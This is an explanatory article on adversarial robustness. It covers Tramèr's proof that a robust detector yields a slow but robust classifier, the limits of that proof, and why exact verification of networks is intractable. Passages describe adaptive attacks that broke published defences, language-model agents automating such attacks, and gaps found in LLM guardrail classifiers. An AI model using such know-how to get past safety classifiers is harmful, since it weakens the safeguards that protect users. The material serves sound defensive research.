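# Why robust classifiers that are too slow to use still matter

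## What does it mean for a robust classifier to exist but be unusable?

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that deals with inputs slightly and deliberately altered to make a classifier fail. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most researchers try to build classifiers that withstand such alterations and still run at ordinary speed. A smaller body of theory describes classifiers that would withstand them but are too slow for anyone to run, because labelling a single input can mean examining every small alteration of it. In the best-known example, Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that such a search can turn any program that reliably flags altered inputs into a classifier that labels them correctly when the alterations are half as large.

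### Adversarial examples and perturbation balls

Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In the usual illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly. They moved each number in the image by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in whichever direction would increase the network's error. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the two pictures, which look the same to a human viewer. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. Physical objects can be altered too. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving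 cars.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change matters. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n numbers by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights have average size m, and every number moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n. Each number changes too little to notice, but there are thousands of them, so the score changes a lot. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, since its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. It rarely hits the few directions that cause trouble, so the field studies the worst change of a given size more than the typical one.

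That requires a way to measure the size of a change, and two are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that a limit of ε on this distance means the attacker cannot modify any pixel by more than ε. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, and ε is its radius.

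*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 robust models, uses the standard radii, which limit how much an attacker may change an image. Brightness is measured from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the radii are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the radius is 4/255 in ℓ∞. The two CIFAR-10 limits allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. But the ℓ2 limit allows an attacker to change one number by half its full range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

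Neither ball models a real attacker well, since someone writing a malicious program can change as much of it as they like, provided it still works. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but still defend the small balls. They argue that although robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness against realistic attacks, a classifier that fails inside it will almost certainly fail against those attacks too. A precisely specified ball also lets researchers define robustness and prove theorems about it.

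### Risk, robust risk and the option to reject

Tramèr defines three quantities, and everything later in this subject depends on them. Let x be an input drawn at random from the task, y its true label, f the classifier, and d the chosen distance. He writes each quantity as an average over such draws, which is equivalent to a probability.

Risk: R(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

Robust risk at ε: R_adv(f, ε) = Pr[ some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y ]

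Risk is the error rate on clean inputs. Robust risk is the share of examples for which the classifier mislabels at least one point in the perturbation ball, and robust accuracy is one minus that share. Since each example lies in its own ball, robust risk can never be lower than risk.

A detector is a classifier that can also output "reject" instead of a label. It needs its own definition of robustness, because rejecting a tampered input is a good outcome.

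Robust risk with detection at ε: R_adv-det(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ∉ {y, reject} ]

The detector succeeds on an example if it labels the clean input correctly and, everywhere else in the ball, either gives the right label or rejects. Without the condition on the clean input, a detector that rejected everything would score perfectly.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and keeps 75.28% correct under attack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Out of 100 images, it gets roughly 94 right, and for about 18 of those the attack finds a nearby input that the model mislabels. A hypothetical reject option might catch every such input around 10 of the 18 while still accepting the clean originals, but also reject 3 clean images that the model had classified correctly even under attack. Robust accuracy with detection would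 then be about 82%. On these definitions, rejection looks like an easy way to gain robustness, and many researchers thought detection was the easier problem.

The 75.28% measures how often a particular set of attacks failed. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but attacks can miss failures that exist, so the figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. One can in principle compute robust risk exactly, by checking every point in the ball or solving the equivalent optimisation problem exactly, but Carlini and colleagues note that this is usually intractable. Random sampling is no substitute. By their arithmetic, a tester who runs a million random trials on a system that fails one time in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. A certificate gives a firmer guarantee than an attack because it proves that the classifier's label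 is constant over a given ball.

### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

The main practical method for making classifiers robust is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and trains it on the perturbed inputs the attack finds. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on handwritten digits, giving equal weight to clean and perturbed images, and cut the error rate on their own adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the point in each training example's ball where the model's loss (its numerical penalty for error) is highest, and the outer problem is to choose the model that keeps those worst losses low on average. To solve the inner problem, they used projected gradient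 descent, which starts at a random point in the ball, takes repeated small steps that increase the loss, and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the ball. They couldn't prove that this finds the worst point, but up to 100,000 restarts on the same image ended at very similar losses. They acknowledged that isolated worse points might still exist. Theorists often study an idealised version, robust empirical risk minimisation, in which the learner picks the model with the fewest training examples that an attacker could get misclassified anywhere in their balls. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. The method has since improved to the 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison, but that robust model is less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5% right, 5.9 points more.

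Many other defences have looked better than adversarial training for a while, but they usually fell to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Under the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker builds the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence, and if the defender then changes anything, the attacker gets another turn. This rule is needed because a defence can disable the standard attacks without making anything safer. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that replaced a routine component of the network with one that makes its output jump at tiny changes of input. Gradient-based attacks failed because they need the output to change smoothly, but the network still mislabelled the same inputs. Tramèr and colleagues broke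 this defence and the twelve other published defences they examined, although nearly every original paper had included some sort of adaptive attack. They concluded that such attacks "cannot be automated", but language-model agents have since automated some of them. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best combination of agents built on that year's models broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises.

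### What a robust classifier costs

Calling a classifier "too slow" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the classifier needs too much training data, computation during training, or computation at prediction time, when it labels a new input.

Learning theorists usually measure the data a task requires separately from the computing time. A task's sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error, however long the computation takes. Adversarial training mostly adds computing time. Each update to the model requires running an attack first, and a ten-step attack adds about ten rounds of computation through the network. Once trained, the network labels an image in a single pass, as fast as an unprotected network of the same size. By contrast, a nearest-neighbour classifier simply stores its training examples and does all its work at prediction time,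 when it compares the new input with every stored example.

Tramèr's construction takes a finished detector and leaves its training alone. When the detector accepts an input, the classifier copies its label. The classifier searches the ball around an input only when the detector rejects it. It therefore needs exactly the same training data and training time as the detector, and all the extra computation happens at prediction. This computation makes the classifier inefficient in the theoretical sense, meaning that its running time grows too fast for inputs of realistic size, typically exponentially in the number of values in the input. Faster hardware barely helps with exponential growth, because each added value multiplies the work.

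### Existing, having a recipe, and running

Claims about robust classifiers differ in strength, and chess can illustrate the differences. Chess has no chance or hidden information, and the rules on repetition and on moves without progress can keep it finite. Ernst Zermelo's theorem of 1913 implies that either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Perfect play therefore exists, and so does a complete method for finding it: list every legal move, judge the position after each one by the same method, continue down to the end of the game, and choose the move that leaves the opponent worst off. A student could program this in an afternoon, but nobody would ever see the program's first move because there are too many possible games to search. Claude Shannon's conservative estimate from 1950 was about 10^120.

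For chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, people have computed and stored the results of perfect play, so a computer can look up a perfect move at once. A method for finding perfect moves also exists for the full game, but it requires far too much computation to use.

Existence can also come with no recipe attached. In Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides, a short argument shows that the first player has a winning strategy: if the second player had one, the first could steal it. Nobody can read off a single move from that argument. (The chess recipe would work for Hex as well, and on a large board it would be just as hopeless.)

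The same gradation applies to classifiers. An existence result proves that a robust classifier exists but doesn't necessarily show how to build it. Goodfellow and colleagues cited the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can represent any function to any accuracy, including one that resists adversarial examples. The theorem does not guarantee that a training method would find that network. Tiny changes to an image do not seem to affect human eyesight, which gives most researchers a less formal reason to believe that a robust classifier exists. An explicit construction is a stronger result because it fully specifies a procedure that outputs the classifier's label for any input, whatever its running time. Tramèr's classifier is an explicit construction, given a detector to start from. Engineers want a stronger result still, a procedure that returns its label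 in reasonable time. An adversarially trained network does that, with the imperfect accuracy reported above.

A robust classifier can exist but be unusable if we know how to construct it but nobody can run it. Such a classifier stops no attacks. If labeling one input takes longer than the age of the universe, nobody can even measure the classifier's accuracy on a test set. Showing only that robust classifiers are possible would also add little, because most people in the field already believed it. Tramèr raised this objection to his own theorem, acknowledging that readers might find an inefficient result "of limited use".

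## How does searching the ball turn a detector into a classifier?

When a detector rejects an input, it doesn't indicate the right label, so Tramèr's construction gets the label from nearby inputs. If an attacker has altered a photograph of a panda only slightly, the original is still nearby, and a good detector accepts it and labels it "panda". The classifier doesn't have to identify the original. It can use the label of any nearby input that the detector accepts, because a robust enough detector gives them all the same label.

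### The theorem and the procedure

The result is Theorem 4 in the paper, and it holds for any metric. A metric is a distance d that is zero only between identical inputs, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going through a third input is never shorter than going directly.

Theorem 4. Suppose a detector f_det has risk R(f_det) = α and robust risk with detection R_adv-det(f_det, ε) = β. Then one can construct an explicit but inefficient classifier f_clf with

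R(f_clf) ≤ α and R_adv(f_clf, ε/2) ≤ β.

Here α is the detector's error rate on clean inputs, and β is the share of examples for which it fails somewhere in the surrounding ball of radius ε. The classifier's error rate is at most α on clean inputs and at most β against an attacker who can change each input by up to ε/2. Given an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows.

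1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector returns a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for any input x′ that the detector accepts, and return the detector's label for x′.
3. If the detector rejects everything in that ball, return a label picked uniformly at random.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector labels 91% of clean images correctly and has a robust accuracy with detection of 82% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. The procedure then gives a classifier that labels at least 91% of clean images correctly and has a robust accuracy of at least 82% at radius 4/255. However, the search is an intractable optimisation problem when the detector is a neural network.

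### Why the search cannot return a wrong label

The proof shows, one example at a time, that the classifier fails only where the detector also fails. Let x be a clean input with true label y, and suppose the classifier is not robust on x at radius ε/2. Then the classifier returns a wrong label ŷ for some x̂ within ε/2 of x. This could have happened in three ways.

If the detector accepted x̂ and labelled it ŷ, it mislabelled a point in the ball of radius ε around x, since x̂ is within ε/2 of x.

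Or the detector rejected x̂, and the search turned up an accepted input x′ with the label ŷ. The search goes no further than ε/2 from x̂, so by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Here too the detector has mislabelled a point within ε of x.

The other way to get a wrong answer is for the search to find nothing, so that the classifier returns a guess. Since x lies within ε/2 of x̂, the search covered x, so the detector must have rejected it. A detector that rejects a clean input fails on that example by definition.

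So whenever the classifier fails on an example at radius ε/2, the detector fails on that example at radius ε, which means the classifier's robust risk is at most β. Whenever the detector labels a clean input correctly, the classifier outputs the same label, so its risk on clean inputs is at most α.

The radius is exactly half because of two conditions in the proof. If the attacker can move x a distance r and the search covers a distance s, then s must be at least r, or the search could miss x and find nothing. The search may also continue in the attacker's direction and end r + s away from x. The detector must still be right there, so r + s must not exceed ε. The largest r that satisfies both conditions is ε/2.

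The requirement that the detector label clean inputs correctly is just as important, because a classifier built from a detector that rejected every input could only guess.

The detector must also be right at every point in the ball, including points no real attacker would ever find. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study a different kind of detection and note that Tramèr's reduction does not apply to it. They let attackers submit any input but limit their computing power, and they measure how often a defender flags inputs from a whole distribution, not whether it catches each one. The limit on computing power alone could break the reduction. Suppose the ball contains one input that the detector mislabels without flagging, so well hidden that no attacker could find it in a reasonable time. The detector is safe against such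 attackers, but an exhaustive search could find that input and return its wrong label.

### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the distance between two inputs is their absolute difference. A clean input is equally likely to be 0, with label A, or 10, with label B. The detector labels everything from −1 to 1 as A and everything from 9 to 11 as B, and it rejects the rest.

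This detector is robust at ε = 8. An attacker starting from 0 can reach any point between −8 and 8, and the detector either labels that point A or rejects it. An attacker starting from 10 can reach any point between 2 and 18, which the detector either labels B or rejects. Both α and β are zero, so by the theorem, there is a classifier that makes no mistakes at radius 4.

When the classifier receives the input 4, the detector rejects it, so the classifier searches from 0 to 8. The only accepted inputs it finds lie between 0 and 1 and have label A, so it returns A. This is correct, because 0 is the only clean input from which an attacker could have reached 4. For the input 6, the classifier searches from 2 to 10, finds only accepted inputs with label B, and returns B. For the input 20, it finds no accepted inputs and guesses. A wrong guess here does not affect its robustness, because an attacker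 cannot reach 20 from any clean input.

A search radius of 5 is too large. At input 5, the search runs from 0 to 10, which includes accepted inputs labeled A between 0 and 1 and accepted inputs labeled B between 9 and 10. The classifier returns whichever label it finds first. The theorem still holds, because a search radius of 5 requires a detector that is robust at ε = 10. This detector isn't, since an attacker who starts from 0 can move to 9 and get the label B.

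No construction can guarantee a classifier that is robust at any fixed fraction of the detector's radius larger than one half. For example, a detector that accepts only the clean inputs 0 and 10, which belong to different classes, is robust at every ε below 10, such as 9.9. But an attacker with a range of 5 can reach the input 5 from either clean input, and any label for 5 will be wrong for one of them, so no classifier is robust at radius 5 on both.

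To see how the detector's mistakes affect the classifier, suppose 4 is also a clean input with label A, as likely as the other two. The detector wrongly rejects it, so α and β are now both 1/3. The classifier gets 4 right because its search finds the inputs near 0, so its clean risk is zero, lower than the detector's. But an attacker can move 4 to 8, where the search covers 4 to 12 and finds only B, so the classifier's robust risk is 1/3, the same as the detector's.

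The factor of two also matters for impossibility results. If no classifier can be robust at radius r, then no detector can be robust at 2r, because the construction would turn that detector into the impossible classifier. Tramèr applies this reasoning to a 2019 theorem by Tsipras and colleagues, which shows that on certain tasks, every classifier that is accurate enough on clean inputs has a high robust risk at some radius ε. He states the consequence for detectors at radius ε/2, but the argument only supports it at 2ε. On the line, for example, no classifier is robust at 5 on both 0 and 10, but this cannot rule out robust detectors at 2.5, because the detector above is robust even at 8. Detection becomes impossible at radius 10, where each clean input lies in the other's ball. The error does not affect Theorem 4. Results about computing time don't carry over to detectors at any radius, because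 the construction turns even a fast detector into a slow classifier.

### The same idea in error-correcting codes

Engineers have used the same reasoning since around 1950 to send messages over unreliable lines. The sender uses only certain strings of bits, called codewords, so a receiver who gets any other string knows that an error occurred. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of positions in which they differ, and the smallest Hamming distance between any two codewords is the code's minimum distance, D.

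A receiver can detect up to D − 1 errors, because turning one codeword into another takes at least D errors. Correcting errors is harder. The usual method, minimum distance decoding, picks the codeword nearest to the received string. It always corrects up to (D − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, because balls of that radius around the codewords do not overlap.

In the three-bit repetition code, the sender transmits 000 for a zero and 111 for a one. D is 3, so a receiver can detect two errors or correct one. Suppose 010 arrives. Either the sender sent 000 and one bit flipped, or the sender sent 111 and two bits flipped. A receiver who only wants to detect errors will detect one in both cases, since 010 is not a codeword. A receiver who wants to correct errors picks 000, the nearer codeword, and is wrong if two bits flipped.

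Tramèr presents his construction as an analogue of minimum distance decoding, with clean inputs as codewords and altered inputs as noisy messages. The repetition code is a special case of Theorem 4. In the three-bit version, the detector labels 000 as A and 111 as B and rejects the other six strings. This detector is robust at ε = 2. For the input 010, the classifier searches all strings within distance 1, which are 010, 110, 000 and 011. The detector accepts only 000, so the classifier returns A.

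If a code can detect α errors, any two codewords are at least α + 1 apart, and the code can correct α/2 errors, rounded down. His summary of this result is slightly loose, since it gives the distance as at least α and leaves out the rounding. For example, the two-bit code with codewords 00 and 11 has distance 2, but it detects only one error, because two errors turn one codeword into the other. It corrects none, since 01 is equally close to both. Theorem 4 is consistent with this. With ε = 1 the search radius is 1/2, and a Hamming ball of radius 1/2 contains only its centre, so the theorem still holds but doesn't guarantee robustness to any change.

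The decoder looks for the nearest codeword, whereas Tramèr's classifier uses any accepted input, whether or not it is clean. Choosing the nearest accepted input would give the same guarantee, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂, so the nearest accepted input must also lie within that distance. The user would also not have to fix ε in advance. The more important difference is that a code's designers can place the codewords far apart and give them a structure that lets the receiver decode without a search, whereas the photographs in CIFAR-10 cannot be designed this way.

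### From a classifier back to a detector

The construction also has a reverse.

Theorem 5. Suppose a classifier f_clf has robust risk R_adv(f_clf, ε/2) = β. Then one can construct an explicit but inefficient detector f_det with

R(f_det) ≤ β and R_adv-det(f_det, ε) ≤ β.

The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and records the label. It then searches the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for any input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂, and otherwise it returns the label. It therefore rejects inputs within ε/2 of the classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes.

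To prove this, take an example with clean input x and label y on which the classifier is robust at ε/2. The classifier gives every input within ε/2 of x the label y, so the search around x finds no disagreement and the detector correctly returns y. Now suppose the detector returned a wrong label ŷ for some x̂ within ε of x. Then the classifier must give the label ŷ to everything within ε/2 of x̂, or the detector would have rejected x̂. Take a point x* within ε/2 of both x and x̂. The classifier must label x* as y because it is near x, and as ŷ because it is near x̂, which is a contradiction. So the detector succeeds on every example on which the classifier is robust at ε/2.

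On the line, a classifier that answers A below 5 and B from 5 upwards is robust at radius 4 on both 0 and 10. The detector built from it searches a distance of 4 in each direction, so it answers A below 1 and B from 9 upwards, and rejects everything in between. Between the two clean inputs, this is almost exactly the detector the example started with.

Theorem 5 is weaker than Theorem 4 in that it preserves robust accuracy but not clean accuracy. Suppose there is also a clean input at 3 with label A, as likely as the other two. The classifier labels it correctly, so its clean accuracy is perfect, but an attacker can push 3 to 7 and get the label B. The new detector finds that the boundary is within 4 of 3 and rejects the clean input, so its clean accuracy is only two thirds, the same as the classifier's robust accuracy.

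Tramèr points out that the two figures are always equal, and on real data the loss is substantial. If we take the 75.28% robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison at face value, Theorem 5 gives a detector with at least that robust accuracy at twice the radius, 16/255. But the detector would also reject the roughly 18 in every 100 clean images that the model labels correctly only when nobody attacks them. For the same reason, turning a detector into a classifier and back could produce a worse detector than the original, since the clean risk could rise from α to β.

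*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) generalises Theorem 5, for tasks with two labels, by letting the search radius vary. If the classifier is correct everywhere within distance m of a clean input, and the detector searches within a radius s no larger than m, then the detector gives the correct label out to m − s and never gives a wrong one out to m + s. In Theorem 5, s equals m. When m is 4, this rules out wrong labels out to 8 but guarantees the correct label only at the clean input itself. Reducing s to 1 guarantees the correct label out to 3 but rules out wrong labels only out to 5.

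Rejecting an input can cause problems that the usual definition of robust risk with detection ignores. If a self-driving car's system rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, the car may need a human to step in. Chen and colleagues tested a detector called CCAT on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50% at ℓ∞ radius 0.4. But for 99.30% of the test images, the detector rejected some change no larger than 0.02, and all those rejections count as successes under the usual definition. Tramèr's classifier would have to supply a label in each of these cases, which it would find by searching the ball.

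### Which distances the theorems cover

Tramèr states both theorems for an arbitrary metric. This is correct for Theorem 4, whose proof uses only the definition of a metric. The proof of Theorem 5 also needs the point x*, within ε/2 of both x and x̂, and the definition of a metric does not guarantee that such a point exists.

When the inputs are lists of real numbers and the distance comes from a norm, as both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 do, the average of x and x̂ is a suitable point because its distance from each is exactly half the distance between them. Chen and colleagues assume this kind of distance, and in their proof they write the point they need as a weighted average of the two inputs.

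Bit strings under Hamming distance can lack a midpoint, and then Theorem 5 fails. In the smallest case, the inputs are single bits, 0 with label A and 1 with label B, equally likely. Let ε = 1. A ball of radius 1/2 contains only its centre, so a classifier that labels both bits correctly has zero robust risk at ε/2. Theorem 5 then implies that some detector has zero robust risk with detection at radius 1, but none exists. To succeed on the clean input 1, a detector has to answer B there. To succeed on the clean input 0, it must not answer B at 1, because an attacker can flip the bit. Every detector therefore fails on at least one of the two inputs, and its robust risk with detection is at least 1/2. The theorem is stated too broadly, so no proof can establish it in its current form.

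The same thing can happen with longer strings whenever ε is odd. When ε is even, flipping back half of the altered bits gives a suitable x*. The values in a digital image also change in whole-number steps, but the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 avoids the problem because 8 is even. If two 8-bit images differ by at most 8 steps in every value, some third image is within 4 steps of both.

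A halfway condition is easy to add. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reuses the step from classifier to detector for general sets of allowed changes, with a search radius of a third instead of a half. Its theorem explicitly assumes that some smaller set of changes, applied three times in a row, gives exactly the full set. Such conditions hold automatically for the norms that most of the field uses, so for those norms Tramèr's conclusion that robust detection and robust classification are "(near)-equivalent" stands, if we disregard computing time and the loss of clean accuracy in one direction.

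Adversarial patches fall outside both theorems. A patch attacker, like someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign, can change one small region of an image in any way but can't change the rest. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of contiguous pixels it covers, and Tramèr notes that this measure violates the triangle inequality. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing the top left pixel is a patch of size 1, and so is changing the bottom right pixel. By the triangle inequality, the combined change should have a size of at most 2, but the smallest square patch that covers both corners covers all 1,024 pixels.

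This breaks the step of the proof in which the search finds x′. The attacker has put one patch on x, and the search puts another one somewhere else, so x′ differs from x by two patches. A detector that withstands any single patch may still mislabel x′. (If the patch always sits in the same known place, two patches amount to one, and the detector gives an equally robust classifier with no halving at all.)

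The argument still works for patches if the detector meets a stronger requirement. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) defines, for a different purpose, the set of all inputs that share a possible perturbation with x. If perturbations are limited to a ball of radius r, this set is the ball of radius 2r around x. If a detector is robust on that whole set, and the classifier searches every input that an attacker could have turned into x̂, all three cases of Tramèr's proof hold without any metric. For patches, the set contains everything that two patches can produce from x, so a detector would have to withstand two patches placed anywhere to yield a classifier that withstands one.

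We could instead count the changed pixels wherever they are, which does define a metric. A detector that is robust to any 50 changed pixels yields a classifier that is robust to any 25, and so to any change within a 5-by-5 patch. But the detector would also have to withstand changes scattered across the whole image, which no single sticker could produce.

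## Why can the search not be run, and what do practical systems do instead?

Suppose a CIFAR-10 detector is robust at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Whenever it rejects an image, Tramèr's classifier has to search the ball of radius 4/255 around that image. The image has 3,072 values, and each has nine options: stay the same, or move up or down by one to four brightness steps. The ball holds up to 9^3072 images, or about 10^2931. A computer that had tested a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have covered every combination of just 37 values, about twelve of the image's 1,024 pixels. Even if each value may move by only one step, the ball still holds more than 10^1465 images.

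### Why smarter exact methods also fail

The search becomes difficult when the model is not linear; the ball's huge size alone doesn't make it impossible. The ball is just as large for the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, but moving each value by ε in the direction set by the sign of its weight gives the worst point immediately.

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is active when it passes a positive number on unchanged, and inactive when it replaces a negative number with zero. If we fix the state of every ReLU, the network becomes linear, and a standard method, linear programming, can quickly check whether any point in the ball fits those states and produces a given output. An exact search can therefore go through the combinations of states instead of the points. But n ReLUs can have 2^n combinations, as *Reluplex*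 (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out. The paper studied small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each had 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, and a fast method for solving any one of these problems would give a fast method for them all. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three kinds of parts:

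- "not a" becomes 1 − a.
- "q₁ or q₂ or q₃" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which takes one ReLU. The result is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- "All n clauses are true" becomes the sum of the n clause outputs, which is n only if every clause is true.

Each input may range from 0 to 1, so the allowed inputs form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around the point where every input is 1/2. A program that could always tell quickly whether a ball contains a point with a given output would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

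The inputs can also be fractions, which complicates the proof. "a and not a" is never true, but we can write it as the two clauses "a or a or a" and "not a or not a or not a". With a = 1/2, both clause outputs are 1 and the sum is 2, as if the puzzle had a solution. The network therefore needs an extra part that rules out fractions. Katz and colleagues used max(0, δ − a) + max(0, a − 1 + δ), for a tiny number δ, and required the result to lie between 0 and δ. But at a = 1/2 the result is 0, which meets the requirement. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noted flaws in this step and in the argument that solutions are easy to check, and they repaired both. (Requiring the result to be exactly δ is enough, because between 0 and 1 that happens only at the two ends.)

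They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. But if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit, the problem takes only polynomial time, even as the number of inputs grows. So the hardness comes more from the ReLUs than from the number of pixels. This is a worst-case result: if P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no method is fast on every network, but one may still be fast on the networks that people train. Under suitable assumptions, some learning algorithms provably avoid the search.

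### What exact verifiers can handle

Programs called verifiers try to settle such questions exactly for real networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from their annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property such as "no point in this ball changes the label", and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It first computes rough bounds on the network's outputs over the whole ball. If the bounds are too loose, it picks a ReLU, treats the active and inactive cases separately, and computes tighter bounds for each. When the bounds settle most cases early, the verifier checks only a tiny part of the 2^n combinations. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude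 Code, solved 3,108 problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

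In 2017, some of the proofs about the aircraft networks took days and others never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many proofs about the same networks. It also solved all 100 problems that the organisers had made from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Someone with a detector as small as the aircraft networks could probably run Tramèr's construction on it, since checking whether a ball contains an accepted input is the same kind of problem.

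The VGG16 result is less impressive than it looks, because some of those problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The people who set the CIFAR-100 problems had removed the images that a simple method could handle, which makes that result look worse than it is. The vision transformer result is harder to interpret because another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems but gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless some tool produces a counterexample, so some of ACT's 200 proofs may be wrong. Even exact verifiers can make errors, because many of them assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas computers round. A point very close to the decision boundary can therefore fall on either side, depending on the software.

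Six networks that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained to be easy to verify are a better guide to what can be proved for photographs. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255, the best of these networks labelled 57.19% of clean images correctly, and the verifier proved 35.49% robust. Both figures are far below those of the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, but that model's robust accuracy was estimated by attacking it, not proved. At 2/255, one network reached 83.54% clean accuracy with 66.04% proved robust. The verifier ran out of time on 6.58% of the images for this network and on 14.33% for a wider version of it.

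Exact verification of an entire large language model is infeasible. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) studied guardrail classifiers, which screen the text going into or out of a chatbot for harmful content. They note that standard verification methods do not scale to modern transformers, partly because errors in the bounds build up from layer to layer. They therefore verified only the last step, which is essentially a linear model, so its worst point is again easy to write down. They drew boxes around the internal representations of known harmful prompts in three classifiers, the largest built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Every classifier would have let through some points in its boxes. But nobody can turn such a point back into text, so it is unclear whether any real prompt would produce it.

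Time limits also matter more for a classifier under attack than for a competition entry, because an attacker who knows that the classifier relies on a verifier can look for inputs on which the verifier times out.

### What a heuristic search does to each theorem

In practice, people replace the exhaustive search with a heuristic one, such as gradient descent from a few starting points, and hope it finds what they need. This affects the two theorems very differently.

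Much of Theorem 4, which turns a detector into a classifier, still holds when the search is not exhaustive. If the detector is robust on an example, it correctly labels every accepted input within the search radius, however the search finds it, so the search can fail only by finding nothing. The resulting classifier's robust risk is therefore at most β + γ, where β is the detector's robust risk and γ is the share of examples on which the detector is robust but an attacker can make the search find nothing.

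The program can also reject an input when its search finds nothing, instead of guessing. This makes it a detector with a robust risk of at most β at radius ε/2, and it rejects fewer inputs than the original detector. With a poor search it improves little on that detector, but as the search gets better it approaches the classifier that the theorem promises.

But γ could be large. Many detectors return only "accept" or "reject", which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Attackers face the same obstacle, since they search for inputs that are accepted but wrongly labeled. So a detector that looks robust because it defeats gradient-based attacks may also defeat the classifier's search.

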